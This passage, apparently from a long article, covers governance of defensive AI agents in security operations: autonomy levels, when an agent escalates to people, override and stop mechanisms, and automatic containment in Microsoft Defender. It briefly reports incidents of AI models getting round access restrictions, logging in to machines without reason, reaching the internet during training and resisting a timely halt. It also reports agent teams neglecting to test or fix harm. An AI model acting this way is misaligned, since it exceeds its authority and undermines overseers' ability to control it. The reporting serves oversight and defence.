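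The time limit has to fit the action. Five minutes is short enough if wrongly isolating a laptop only interrupts a clerk, but too long if isolating a server stops a factory line within one minute.

Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from logs of acknowledged alerts, the availability of the override channel and on-call records, and they use that probability in their rules for allocating accountability. These records show whether a person could have stepped in, but they don't show whether that person would have noticed the mistake. Anthropic's testers were present for every request and still let most of the dangerous commands through.

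Kang and colleagues tested the framework on two scenarios they devised, not in a working security operations centre. In one, an agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which takes down a service used by customers. Staff were carrying out an approved migration. Rollback works, but the declared scope had no entry for the migration. They propose limiting the agent to advice whenever information about planned changes is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware.

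In the other scenario, maintenance causes clocks to drift, so employees' one-time login codes fail in large numbers. The agent mistakes this for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. Kang and colleagues would no longer let the agent take that step without approval from two people. When clocks are out of step, the agent could use narrower measures, such as slowing logins or asking for further proof of identity.

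The scenarios show that the framework can locate a failure after the fact, but not how often real agents would stay within their scope or how many attacks would succeed while an agent waited. Kang and colleagues accept that the thresholds need adjusting with data from real operations. Both scenarios also depend on a planned change that the agent did not know about, so a company with poor maintenance records would get little protection from a carefully written scope.

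### Choosing how much freedom each action gets

SecODD lets a commander write down how much authority an AI has, but gives less help in deciding how much to grant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, proposes a rule for deciding this, based on five levels. At level 0 a person does the work, and at level 1 the AI advises. At level 2 it acts once a person approves. At level 3 it acts within limits set in advance, while a person can veto its actions and later checks a sample. At level 4 people learn of its actions afterwards, if at all.

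Ghanem also separates three human roles. The operator approves or performs individual actions, like the approver here. The supervisor watches the agent and adjusts its limits within a policy. The accountable owner sets that policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. Dividing the commander's job between a supervisor and an owner makes sense in a large company, because adjusting the limits each week requires knowing the network well and answering for them requires authority over the business.

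Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have:

- Consequence: how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility: whether the company can undo it, and how fast.
- Time-criticality: whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- Verifiability: whether something independent of the agent can check the action.
- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the information behind it, or whether it changes the defences themselves.

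Level 4 is for actions, such as sorting alerts, that do little harm, are quick to undo, have an independent check and give an attacker little to manipulate. An action can have level 3 if it is too urgent for review and is either reversible or independently checkable, or if it misses only one of the conditions for level 4. Serious or irreversible actions belong at level 2 when there is time for a review. The limit is level 1 if an action has no good independent check and is either serious or open to an attacker's influence. Only humans can change the limits.

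Verifiability is the hardest of these to judge, because a second AI model may miss the same mistakes the first one makes. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong machine in 5% of isolations, and a checker misses 10% of the wrong isolations that testers plant. If their mistakes were unrelated, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of all isolations would be wrong and get past the checker. If the company finds that 1.5% do, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, and the checker is much less independent than it looked. Using models from different vendors may not help much, because vendors train on many of the same public sources.

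Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample of those taken within limits will catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one. The article doesn't test this hypothesis, but the fall in refusals during long sessions with Claude Code is consistent with it. Checking afterward can't prevent the outage if a reviewer only discovers a mistaken isolation the next morning, so the prediction matters most for actions that do little harm before someone reverses them.

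Zeltser's matrix is closer to a working document. Each row covers one kind of security work, such as isolating infected machines, and records five decisions: how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what risk remains, and which events or date will trigger a review of its authority. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security as informal, with no policy. Even a table of two or three rows would be a large improvement for them.

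His five levels resemble Ghanem's, but he sets the level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. In a summary for SANS, he calls the move from "supervised" to "conditional" the biggest jump in authority, because the agent then starts to act without a person's approval.

An action counts as a write if the agent can undo every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has, and as a delete if it can't. Isolating a machine is a write. Stopping a suspicious program is a delete because it erases the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what the attacker did. Even quarantining a file is a delete, because restoring it depends on a saved copy that may be missing when the company needs it.

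A good record can justify letting an agent do more without approval. In Zeltser's sample row, an analyst approves every isolation at first. A quarter without errors is grounds for letting the agent isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, if the detections are high-confidence. Approval for every isolation can be restored after two false isolations in a quarter. The number of isolations matters as much as the length of time. After 20 isolations without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300, the upper limit is about 1%.

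Every row expires, and any authority above "supervised" then drops to that level until the accountable person renews it. A significant change of model also reopens the decision. The company should choose the expiry date carefully, because a grant that lapses during an attack would send all the agent's requests back to the approvers at once.

### Disabling one administrator's account

Suppose the intruder on the clerk's laptop has found an administrator's password and used it to log in to the payroll server. The agent's next step would be to disable the administrator's account. That would cut off the intruder's powerful access, but if the agent is wrong, the company would lock out one of the few people who could repair the damage.

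Under SecODD's enterprise example, the account belongs to a production role, so two people must approve the action. Kang and colleagues name the security supervisor and the owner of the account system as the approvers for such high-impact actions. Payroll data is also sensitive, so the action requires explicit authority beforehand. The company could add a context condition letting the agent disable one administrator's account in a severe attack, but the example does not include one.

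Under Ghanem's criteria, the consequences are serious and the attacker can influence the evidence, for instance by making an honest administrator's account look stolen. If there is time for a review, the action belongs at level 2. If the intruder could create new administrator accounts within two minutes, the action could rise to level 3, provided the company has tested that another administrator can restore the account. Ghanem's rule becomes ambiguous if nothing independent can check the agent's conclusion. The action is then urgent and reversible, which allows level 3, but also serious and hard to verify, which points to level 1. Level 1 is the safer answer because the levels are meant as maximums.

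Under Zeltser's test, disabling the account is a write, because the agent can enable it again. If the same command closes the administrator's open sessions and destroys unsaved work, it is a delete. The agent has been reading material that the intruder may have planted, so Zeltser would normally keep either action at "supervised", where one person approves it. A company that needed more speed would have to tighten other limits, such as which accounts the agent can reach.

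All three start with human approval. They allow the agent more freedom when an action is easy to reverse, let the company authorise some urgent actions beforehand, and leave changes to the limits with people. They differ on how many approvers to involve. If two approvers each answer within five minutes 80% of the time, independently of each other, both do so 64% of the time. The second may catch a careless approval by the first, but waiting for both gives the intruder more time. Ghanem would let an agent throttle a suspicious session by itself if the restriction expires automatically, which could slow the intruder while two people decide about the account.

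### Two attempts at putting this into practice

US Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. Its personnel watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October 2026 the head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all work was still human-in-the-loop. Each agent has the same work role as a human member of staff, and the agent teams check in with the human team every day.

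The board is a commander in the sense used here, and the Army set it up before taking people out of individual decisions. That sequence is sensible, though the board will come under pressure. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. A person could hardly approve every action at that pace, so Eubank may be using "human-in-the-loop" loosely.

In July 2026 the UK's NCSC set out a larger plan called Cyber Shield, a national defence in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a federation of agents controlled by individual organisations, which would share information and might, for example, block known malicious domains across the country. System owners would authorise the agents to make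 changes in real time, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The NCSC plans to start with government and critical sectors, such as energy and water, before moving to commercial products.

It is less clear who would command these agents when interests conflict. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that owners, government bodies or regulators could set the agents' limits, and that national operations could run on behalf of the UK or under an organisation's own authority. Suppose a national agent is about to block a network that one hospital's supplier still uses. The hospital's limits might forbid the block while the national limits require it, so someone would have to decide beforehand which prevails.

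Computer Weekly quotes security specialists with more immediate doubts. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old systems and slow software updates to prevent many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and he also worries about cost and governance. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says most breaches result from weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfigured systems. Even an agent with carefully chosen limits does little to protect machines missing from an organisation's inventory.

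The NCSC does not think agentic defence is ready to rely on. In its *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, gave two reasons why defenders can't use AI as attackers do. An attacker's agent can tell that an exploit has worked, but defence often has no clear sign of success. Defensive actions also affect live systems, and a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. According to Martin, Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that a board would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by its own defenders, except that it could phone the defenders to complain.

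Chismon's post recommends that organisations judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and start with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. Ghanem's list overlaps with this one but gives separate weight to urgency, which makes defensive agents attractive, and to the attacker's influence over the evidence, which makes them dangerous. Chismon's preference for human judgement on each action is a reasonable default while the research continues, but it leaves a company with the queues and tired approvers that setting limits in advance is meant to avoid.

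### An attacker who learns the limits

An attacker may find out what limits the commander has set. If the agent can isolate only five laptops in one incident, the attacker can start with six. If the agent must propose actions instead of taking them during maintenance, the attacker can wait for maintenance. The attacker might also fake signs of ransomware on healthy laptops so that the agent disconnects them. Ghanem points out that predictable defences are easier to evade, and that a trick that works against one model often works against others with a similar structure. It is hard to see how a commander setting limits in March could foresee an attack in June that changes by the hour.

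The limits describe what the agent may do, so the company can cap isolations at five laptops per incident without predicting how an intruder will get in. With the earlier outage cost of 2 per laptop, wrong isolations in one incident can add up to at most 10, less than the 12 for wrongly isolating the payroll server. But an attacker who fakes ten incidents could get 50 laptops disconnected, for a total outage cost of 100, unless the company also sets a daily cap.

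Much of what attackers do is also less new than talk of machine speed implies. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, ransomware that spread within and between networks by itself, years before anyone used AI agents for attacks. It reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, but a kill switch kept the number it encrypted to a couple of hundred thousand. The NCSC titled its advice on attacks that use AI agents *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. A commander can write limits for familiar attacks without knowing exactly when they will happen.

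This answers the objection for the agent's own mistakes, but not for the damage the attacker does. If an intruder operates just outside the limits, the agent can't respond until a human approves, and the approvers may have a queue. Wider limits would reduce that advantage but let the agent break more, including when an attacker tricks it. A context condition that widens the limits only in an emergency is a better compromise, but it gives the attacker a reason to fake an emergency. Requiring two independent signs of ransomware, which Kang and colleagues recommend to prevent false alarms, would also help here, as long as the intruder can't produce both from a laptop they already control.

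Expiry dates and quarterly reviews are too slow to correct a bad limit during an attack, so someone with the commander's authority has to be reachable at any hour and able to narrow or widen the agent's limits.

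## How a person takes a decision back from the machine

A commander on call is of little use if the agent never contacts them or keeps working after they tell it to stop. People can take a decision back in three ways. The agent can refer the decision to a person before it acts. A person can override a single action, for example by reconnecting a server the agent has isolated. Or a person can halt the agent, which withdraws some or all of its authority.

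### When the agent should ask

Fixed limits already send some decisions to a person, such as isolating any server. An agent also needs a rule for doubtful cases within its limits. A simple one is to ask when uncertainty times consequence exceeds a threshold:

*q* × *H* > *k*

Here *q* is the probability that the action is a mistake, *H* is the harm a mistaken action would do, and *k* is the loss caused by asking. This is the earlier test for asking a perfect approver, with *q* for 1 − *p*, *H* for the outage cost *C*, and *k* for *p*(*L* − *M*), the expected damage during the wait. The approver's time adds a little to *k*.

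With the earlier numbers, the agent should ask about the payroll server unless it is at least 75% sure the attack is real. For a staff laptop, where waiting does much more damage than a needless outage, it should ask only if it is less than about 14% sure. A single rule for every machine, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", would produce many pointless requests about laptops.

An agent can err by asking a person when it doesn't need to, or by failing to ask when it should. Setting the threshold for asking very low would bring back the queues and careless approvals that limits set in advance are meant to avoid, even though a needless request takes a few minutes and a missed one can cause an outage.

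An agent often fails to ask a person because it is overconfident. Suppose it is 95% sure that someone is attacking the payroll server. It calculates the expected harm from a needless outage as 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and from waiting as 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so it acts. If the agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 95%, the true figures are 4.8 and 2.4, and it should have asked. Better calibration would help, but the agent's confidence can't account for a planned migration that is missing from its data. The company therefore also needs triggers for asking a person that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as an out-of-date maintenance record, conflicting sources, or a type of action the agent has never taken on that network.

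The company can look for both errors in its records. If approvers accept 99 out of 100 requests unchanged, the threshold may be too low, or the approvers may have stopped reading the requests. To find the opposite error, someone has to review a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking and mark those a person would have wanted to see first.

### Whether current models know when to ask

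Most of the evidence on this comes from individual incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model, built to work for long periods, that ran into a restriction meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way round the restriction and then finished its task. It could have stopped and asked. It could also have done so in another case, when it found that a computing resource had disappeared. Instead it began logging in to other running machines that OpenAI says it had no good reason to enter, and it tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees.

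The first incident suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily be more likely to ask, because the persistence that helps it finish hard tasks can also lead it to treat a limit as another obstacle to overcome. A few selected incidents can't show how often models fail to ask.

OpenAI concluded that blocking or approving single actions is not enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, so it built monitoring that examines the whole sequence of actions. When the company replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, but they missed the logins to other machines, which OpenAI considered low in severity. This kind of monitoring provides another way for a decision to reach a person when the agent does not escalate it.

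### When each agent leaves the problem to another

A company may divide its cyber defence among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. Each software team in the study had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. The study covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

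In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even treating only the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost $1,445 on average. The agents had to miss at least one goal, so the results show which one they favoured.

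With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents instead built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Good behaviour by a single agent, or by a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

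Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm or attempted a fix. The researchers then checked how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained once they had accounted for these behaviours:

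| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Advantage left after accounting for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. The lead alone was effective on three of the five models, and the lead and document together brought the sepsis teams back to the range of single agents. Using both also did best on the recommender, though a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part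 of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Requiring coders to escalate every safety concern to the manager did not close the sepsis gap, probably because an agent can escalate only the concerns it notices, and nobody was assigned to check the whole program. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

A security team could have the same trouble if one agent isolates laptops, another resets passwords and a third changes firewall rules. Each may stay within its limits while together they lock out the staff who run payroll. A sensible precaution is to have one agent watch the combined effect and refer problems to a person. Letting that agent pause the others would be safer than giving it the coder's permission to change anything, since an intruder who tricked an agent with that much access could do enormous damage. The researchers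 didn't test this narrower role, and their manager was an AI, so the study can't show how well agents refer decisions to people.

### Undoing one action

Overriding an action is useful only if the company can reverse it soon enough. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the payroll server at 3:00. The analyst notices at 3:10, confirms the mistake at 3:15 and reconnects the server at 3:17. The payroll software then needs 30 minutes to restart and catch up, so the outage lasts 47 minutes even though reconnecting the server took only two.

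A commander who records this action as "reversible in two minutes" will give the agent too much freedom. The company should measure reversal time on its own machines, from the agent's action until people can use the service again. It should also keep what it needs for the reversal, such as backups and administrator accounts, out of the agent's reach.

An override should stop the agent from repeating the action. The agent still has the evidence that led it to isolate the server, and may do so again at 3:18. The software that carries out the agent's commands should block further actions on that server until a person allows them again. The analyst also has to look for other actions that followed from the same mistaken conclusion, such as disabling every account that had logged in to the server.

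In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the technology company TinyFish. For a defensive agent, this could mean choosing a slower action that staff can undo in a minute over a faster one that takes an hour to repair.

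### A stop channel the agent cannot cut

A halt has to work even when the agent has damaged the network. If the stop button is on an internal web page, disconnecting the site also cuts off access to the button. If the agent can disable accounts, it may lock out the analyst who is supposed to stop it. The company needs an emergency account that the agent can't touch and a separate connection to the systems that enforce its permissions.

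To halt an agent, staff need to stop the model, revoke the agent's credentials and cancel its queued commands, preferably with one control. If the agent has already queued a job that resets 500 passwords, that job may continue after the model stops.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stop system for the company's own research computers. It covers every research job that runs a model, including those used for training and evaluation, and halts model output within 35 seconds of a person's decision to intervene. The 35 seconds do not include the time between the alarm and that decision, or the time staff need to repair the damage, which may be much longer. The figure also does not apply to defensive agents at OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own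 safeguards.

The time before the decision can be much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training reached the internet. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning is false, but the September run continued for about five times that long.

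### How much happens between alarm and halt

Suppose a defensive agent starts isolating healthy machines at 2:00, one every five seconds. An alarm sounds after a minute. The analyst acknowledges it three minutes later, as at OpenAI, takes five minutes to decide, and then uses a stop system that takes 35 seconds.

| Time | Event | Machines isolated so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The agent begins | 0 |
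| 2:01:00 | The alarm sounds | 12 |
| 2:04:00 | The analyst acknowledges it | 48 |
| 2:09:00 | The analyst decides to halt the agent | 108 |
| 2:09:35 | The halt takes effect | 115 |

The agent completes 103 isolations between the alarm and the halt. Only seven happen in the last 35 seconds, so a faster stop system would prevent very few of them. If the analyst decided in one minute instead of five, the company would keep 48 more machines online. If the halt took two and a half hours, the agent could complete 1,800 isolations after the alarm.

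Letting the analyst freeze the agent on seeing the alarm and investigate afterwards would save time. With the same 35-second delay, the freeze would take effect at 2:04:35, after 55 isolations. OpenAI's 30-minute rule may suit a training run, which can usually wait, but a defensive agent working at this pace would complete 360 actions in half an hour.

Limits set in advance can do more than any of this. The cap of five laptops per incident would stop the agent after 25 seconds, before the alarm. Allowing only one isolation a minute would reduce the total from 115 to nine, though it would also slow the response to a real attack.

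A company needs to rehearse a halt because many parts of it can fail unnoticed. A useful drill takes place at night, with the people who would be on duty, and measures how long they take to acknowledge the alarm, decide and stop the agent. It should also check whether queued commands stop and whether anyone takes over the agent's work. Even 12 monthly drills without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level, so a company shouldn't rely on a single stop channel.

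### Stopping a defensive agent during an attack

When a company halts a defensive agent, the attacker carries on and may be using AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports attackers' use of such agents in numerous US incidents.

Stopping the agent halfway can also leave the network worse off than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose the agent has reset the administrators' passwords but hasn't yet closed the intruder's open sessions. Stopping it then locks out the administrators and leaves the intruder inside. Staff taking over also need a current list of what the agent has found, done and left unfinished.

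Whether to halt the agent therefore depends on what would happen without it. If nobody is free to take over, each isolation is worth *pL* − *C* by the earlier formula, with *L* = 20. For laptops, where *C* is 2, the agent does more good than harm if more than 10% of its isolations respond to real attacks. For servers like payroll, where *C* is 12, the threshold is 60%. If half the agent's isolations are correct, the commander should take away its authority over servers and let it continue with laptops.

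This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are accidental and that staff can estimate how often it makes them. If an intruder is steering the agent or has stolen its credentials, the company should withdraw all of the agent's authority, because its past accuracy no longer predicts what it will do.

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, also favours partial stops. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that the company wants businesses to base the response on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business processes the agent supports. ServiceNow has an interest in making the decision complicated, but the argument is sound for defensive agents. An analyst would have to choose between several kinds of stop in the middle of an attack, so it would help to prepare two or three in advance, such as "no servers",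 "advice only" and "off".

The company also has to decide what the agent does if the stop system fails. OpenAI designed Control Room so that model output stops in that case. This is a sensible default for research, where a false stop mainly causes delay. If a defensive agent worked this way, an attacker could switch off the defence by disabling the stop system. It might be better for the agent to lose its authority over servers and accounts but keep isolating laptops, up to a small cap.

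### What US agencies ask of the people in charge

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to what Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, calls "rogue" agents. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromises the policies, controls or security measures that define its task or keep it under human oversight. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

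In a company, most of the detailed advice on preparation would fall to the commander. NIST, NSA and CISA want the organisation to give an agent only the access its task requires and instructions that state its limits. They also ask for a written policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. The organisation also needs ways to block, contain or terminate the agent's activity rapidly. Staff should test these controls before relying on them and expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in them.

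The person in charge also has to decide what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity. The agencies count near-misses as incidents, which would include an agent that tried to isolate every server and failed only because it lacked permission. They ask for drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, and for a channel for outsiders to report problems. A supplier whose connection the agent has cut may well notice before the company's own analysts do.

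An action that results from an attacker's planted instructions counts as "instructed" under the agencies' definition, so they would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. That distinction helps investigators, but an analyst who sees healthy servers going offline can't yet tell why it is happening. The company should use the same criteria for stopping the agent whether or not the action was instructed, and determine the cause later.

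Once an incident begins, the practices call for preserving evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. Before the agent resumes, the organisation should verify and strengthen the controls that contain it. If the attack is still going on, the commander will be under pressure to skip this step. Ordinary automation that isolates laptops according to a fixed playbook could do part of the agent's work while staff find out what went wrong.

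## Containing an attack across a whole organisation

A fixed playbook for isolating laptops is enough only while the intruder stays on laptops. If they steal an administrator's password or reach several servers, the company may have to cut off much more, up to its connection to the outside world. Broader actions generally interrupt more people and take longer to undo.

### From one machine to every site

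| Action | Who loses access | Time to undo a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one machine | One employee, or everyone who uses the server | Minutes for a laptop, up to hours for a server | The agent for staff laptops, an approver for servers |
| Disable an account | One person, or every program that logs in with it | Usually minutes | The agent for ordinary staff, an approver for administrators and programs |
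| Revoke all sessions | Everyone who is logged in | No undo; people sign in again over several hours | An approver with authority granted beforehand |
| Cut off a network segment | One department or factory, and whoever depends on it | Minutes for the network rule, hours for the services | An approver, on terms agreed with the people who run that part of the business |
| Disconnect every site | The whole organisation, its customers and suppliers | Days to weeks | The commander or a named deputy |

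The times are rough estimates for a company whose backups and administrator accounts still work.

Security software on a machine isolates it by blocking all network traffic except the link to the security service. The agent can isolate a laptop without approval, because waiting does more harm than a short outage and the laptop usually works again soon after an analyst releases it. Isolating a server may also cut off others. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that runs virtual machines, which are software versions of separate computers, cuts off all of them. An agent limited to isolating one server per incident could therefore still take 20 virtual machines offline.

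Disabling an account makes the company's directory refuse new logins. It may not end sessions that are already open, because many services issue a token at login that works for a set time without the password. An employee who loses access will probably complain within minutes, but if a program uses the account, nobody may notice until a task such as payroll fails. The company's own software can also re-enable the account too early. Microsoft gives the example of an automatic check that re-enables the accounts of all active employees, including one that its security product has just disabled.

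Revoking all sessions cancels everyone's tokens, and the company can't restore them. If 10,000 people have to sign in again, 3% of them need the help desk and each call takes ten minutes, ten help-desk staff would need five hours to handle the 300 calls. An intruder who knows a password can also sign in again, so the company usually has to reset passwords as well. A person should approve revoking all sessions because a mistake disrupts everyone at once and the company can't shorten the disruption by undoing it.

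Staff cut off a segment by changing the rules on firewalls or switches so that one part of the network, such as a warehouse, can't exchange traffic with the rest. Undoing the change takes a minute, but the warehouse may have kept its own record of deliveries in the meantime, and someone has to reconcile it with head office's. The analyst can judge whether the intruder has reached the warehouse, but the warehouse manager knows how many lorries are waiting, so they should agree beforehand when the analyst may cut off the warehouse without calling the manager first.

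Disconnecting every site closes the internet connections and the links between offices, which can also cut off the phones, messaging and remote tools that staff need for the response. Reconnecting is slow because staff first have to check that each system is clean, and one missed machine can restart the attack. An AI agent should not have the technical ability to disconnect every site, but it can list which sites show signs of intrusion.

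### Agreeing on authority before the attack

Reserving the larger steps for people slows containment. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to an AI attack tool, CyberStrikeAI. The attacker planted web shells, hidden programs for controlling a server remotely, on three servers within 13 minutes. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that Canadian officials have dealt with attacks that went from choosing a target to privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Zorz's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), thinks deciding to shut off a production system can still take an hour, even when the alert arrives in seconds.

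CISA briefly addressed this problem in its 30 November 2026 alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", attack tools in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. The agency says these tools let attackers pursue more organisations by more routes. It urges organisations to write playbooks for such attacks and rehearse them regularly. It says the playbooks should cover attacks on internet-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of the permissions that let programs call one another, and exposed passwords or keys.

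CISA also tells organisations to designate authorised users for "preapproved and tested containment actions", but does not discuss giving that authority to a defensive agent. The recommendation is useful for the middle of the ladder, where a mistake could do too much harm to leave the decision to an agent, but an hour of phone calls is too slow. For example, the head of security could decide in advance that the analyst on duty may revoke all sessions if an intruder controls two administrators' accounts. During the attack, the analyst would only have to decide whether the intruder controls those accounts.

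Testing is as important as approval. A rehearsal might show that revoking all sessions also stops the overnight payroll file transfer, which the head of security would want to know before granting the authority. CISA also asks teams to practise preserving evidence, including the contents of a machine's memory. Switching off a compromised machine erases its memory, which is a reason to isolate it first.

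The alert does not specify how drastic the actions approved in advance should be. Disconnecting every site may need advance approval most, because the executives who would normally decide could be asleep, or unreachable because the attacker has disabled the phones. A sensible arrangement would name two or three people who can each order the disconnection, and state when they can do so without consulting anyone.

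### How one product contains attacks by itself

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security software, already takes some of the smaller steps without approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. The feature is a narrow defensive agent that uses machine-learning models, including small language models, to help decide whether an attack is under way, and chooses from a fixed set of responses.

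As Microsoft explains, the software first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It may disable an account or isolate a workstation, though automatic workstation isolation is still a preview feature. It can also "contain" a device by making the other protected machines block communication with it, which works even if the device has no Microsoft software. For critical servers, such as those that check logins, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic so that the server keeps running.

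Microsoft puts its confidence in these containment actions at 99% or higher. This is its own figure for its detectors' precision, the share of detections that are correct. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that a company's rate of false alarms also depends on what happens on its network. Suppose all customers together see 99 real attacks for every false alarm. A company with the usual amount of odd but innocent activity but a tenth of the attacks would see 9.9 real attacks for every false alarm, a precision of 91%. With a hundredth of the attacks, precision would be about 50%. Under the earlier calculation of when to ask, acting at once on the payroll server is better only if precision is above 75%, so the company needs to count its own false alarms to know whether it meets that threshold.

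In a case study of its customer QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 seconds and the isolation took 26. Waiting for a five-minute analyst review would have more than tripled the total. Microsoft suggests that such a delay could have let the attacker steal passwords, though this can't be known. The 128 seconds exclude the time before detection. By Microsoft's timeline, an employee opened the malicious file between 8:30 and 9:22, and the first alert came at 9:23.

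A company can easily misunderstand how much automated action it has approved. Defender has "semi" automation settings, and Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes one of them as requiring approval for all remediation actions. But Microsoft states on its configuration page that attack disruption can still act without manual approval under a "semi" setting. A security manager could therefore reasonably believe that a person must approve an action that Defender can take on its own.

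To exclude a group of devices, the company has to choose "no automated response" for them, which also turns off automated investigation. It can also exclude individual accounts and network addresses. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection. A company that wants to opt out entirely has to open a support case. trackr.live recommends that business managers, not just the security team, decide which machines to exclude, and suggests a tablet in a surgical suite as one candidate. This is sound advice, because a company that accepts the vendor's defaults without reading them in effect leaves the vendor in command.

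Staff can undo each automatic action, though sometimes with difficulty. Releasing an account that Defender has contained requires the Global Administrator role, the most powerful one, which Microsoft advises companies to keep for emergencies, so the analyst on the night shift probably won't have it. Some devices that connect through a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and Microsoft recommends partial isolation for them. Contained accounts are released automatically within five days, and automatic isolation lifts after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* notes. These time limits keep a mistake from lasting indefinitely, but they may let an attacker back in if nobody has investigated. Microsoft warns of the same risk when staff release a machine too early.

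### What shutdowns have cost

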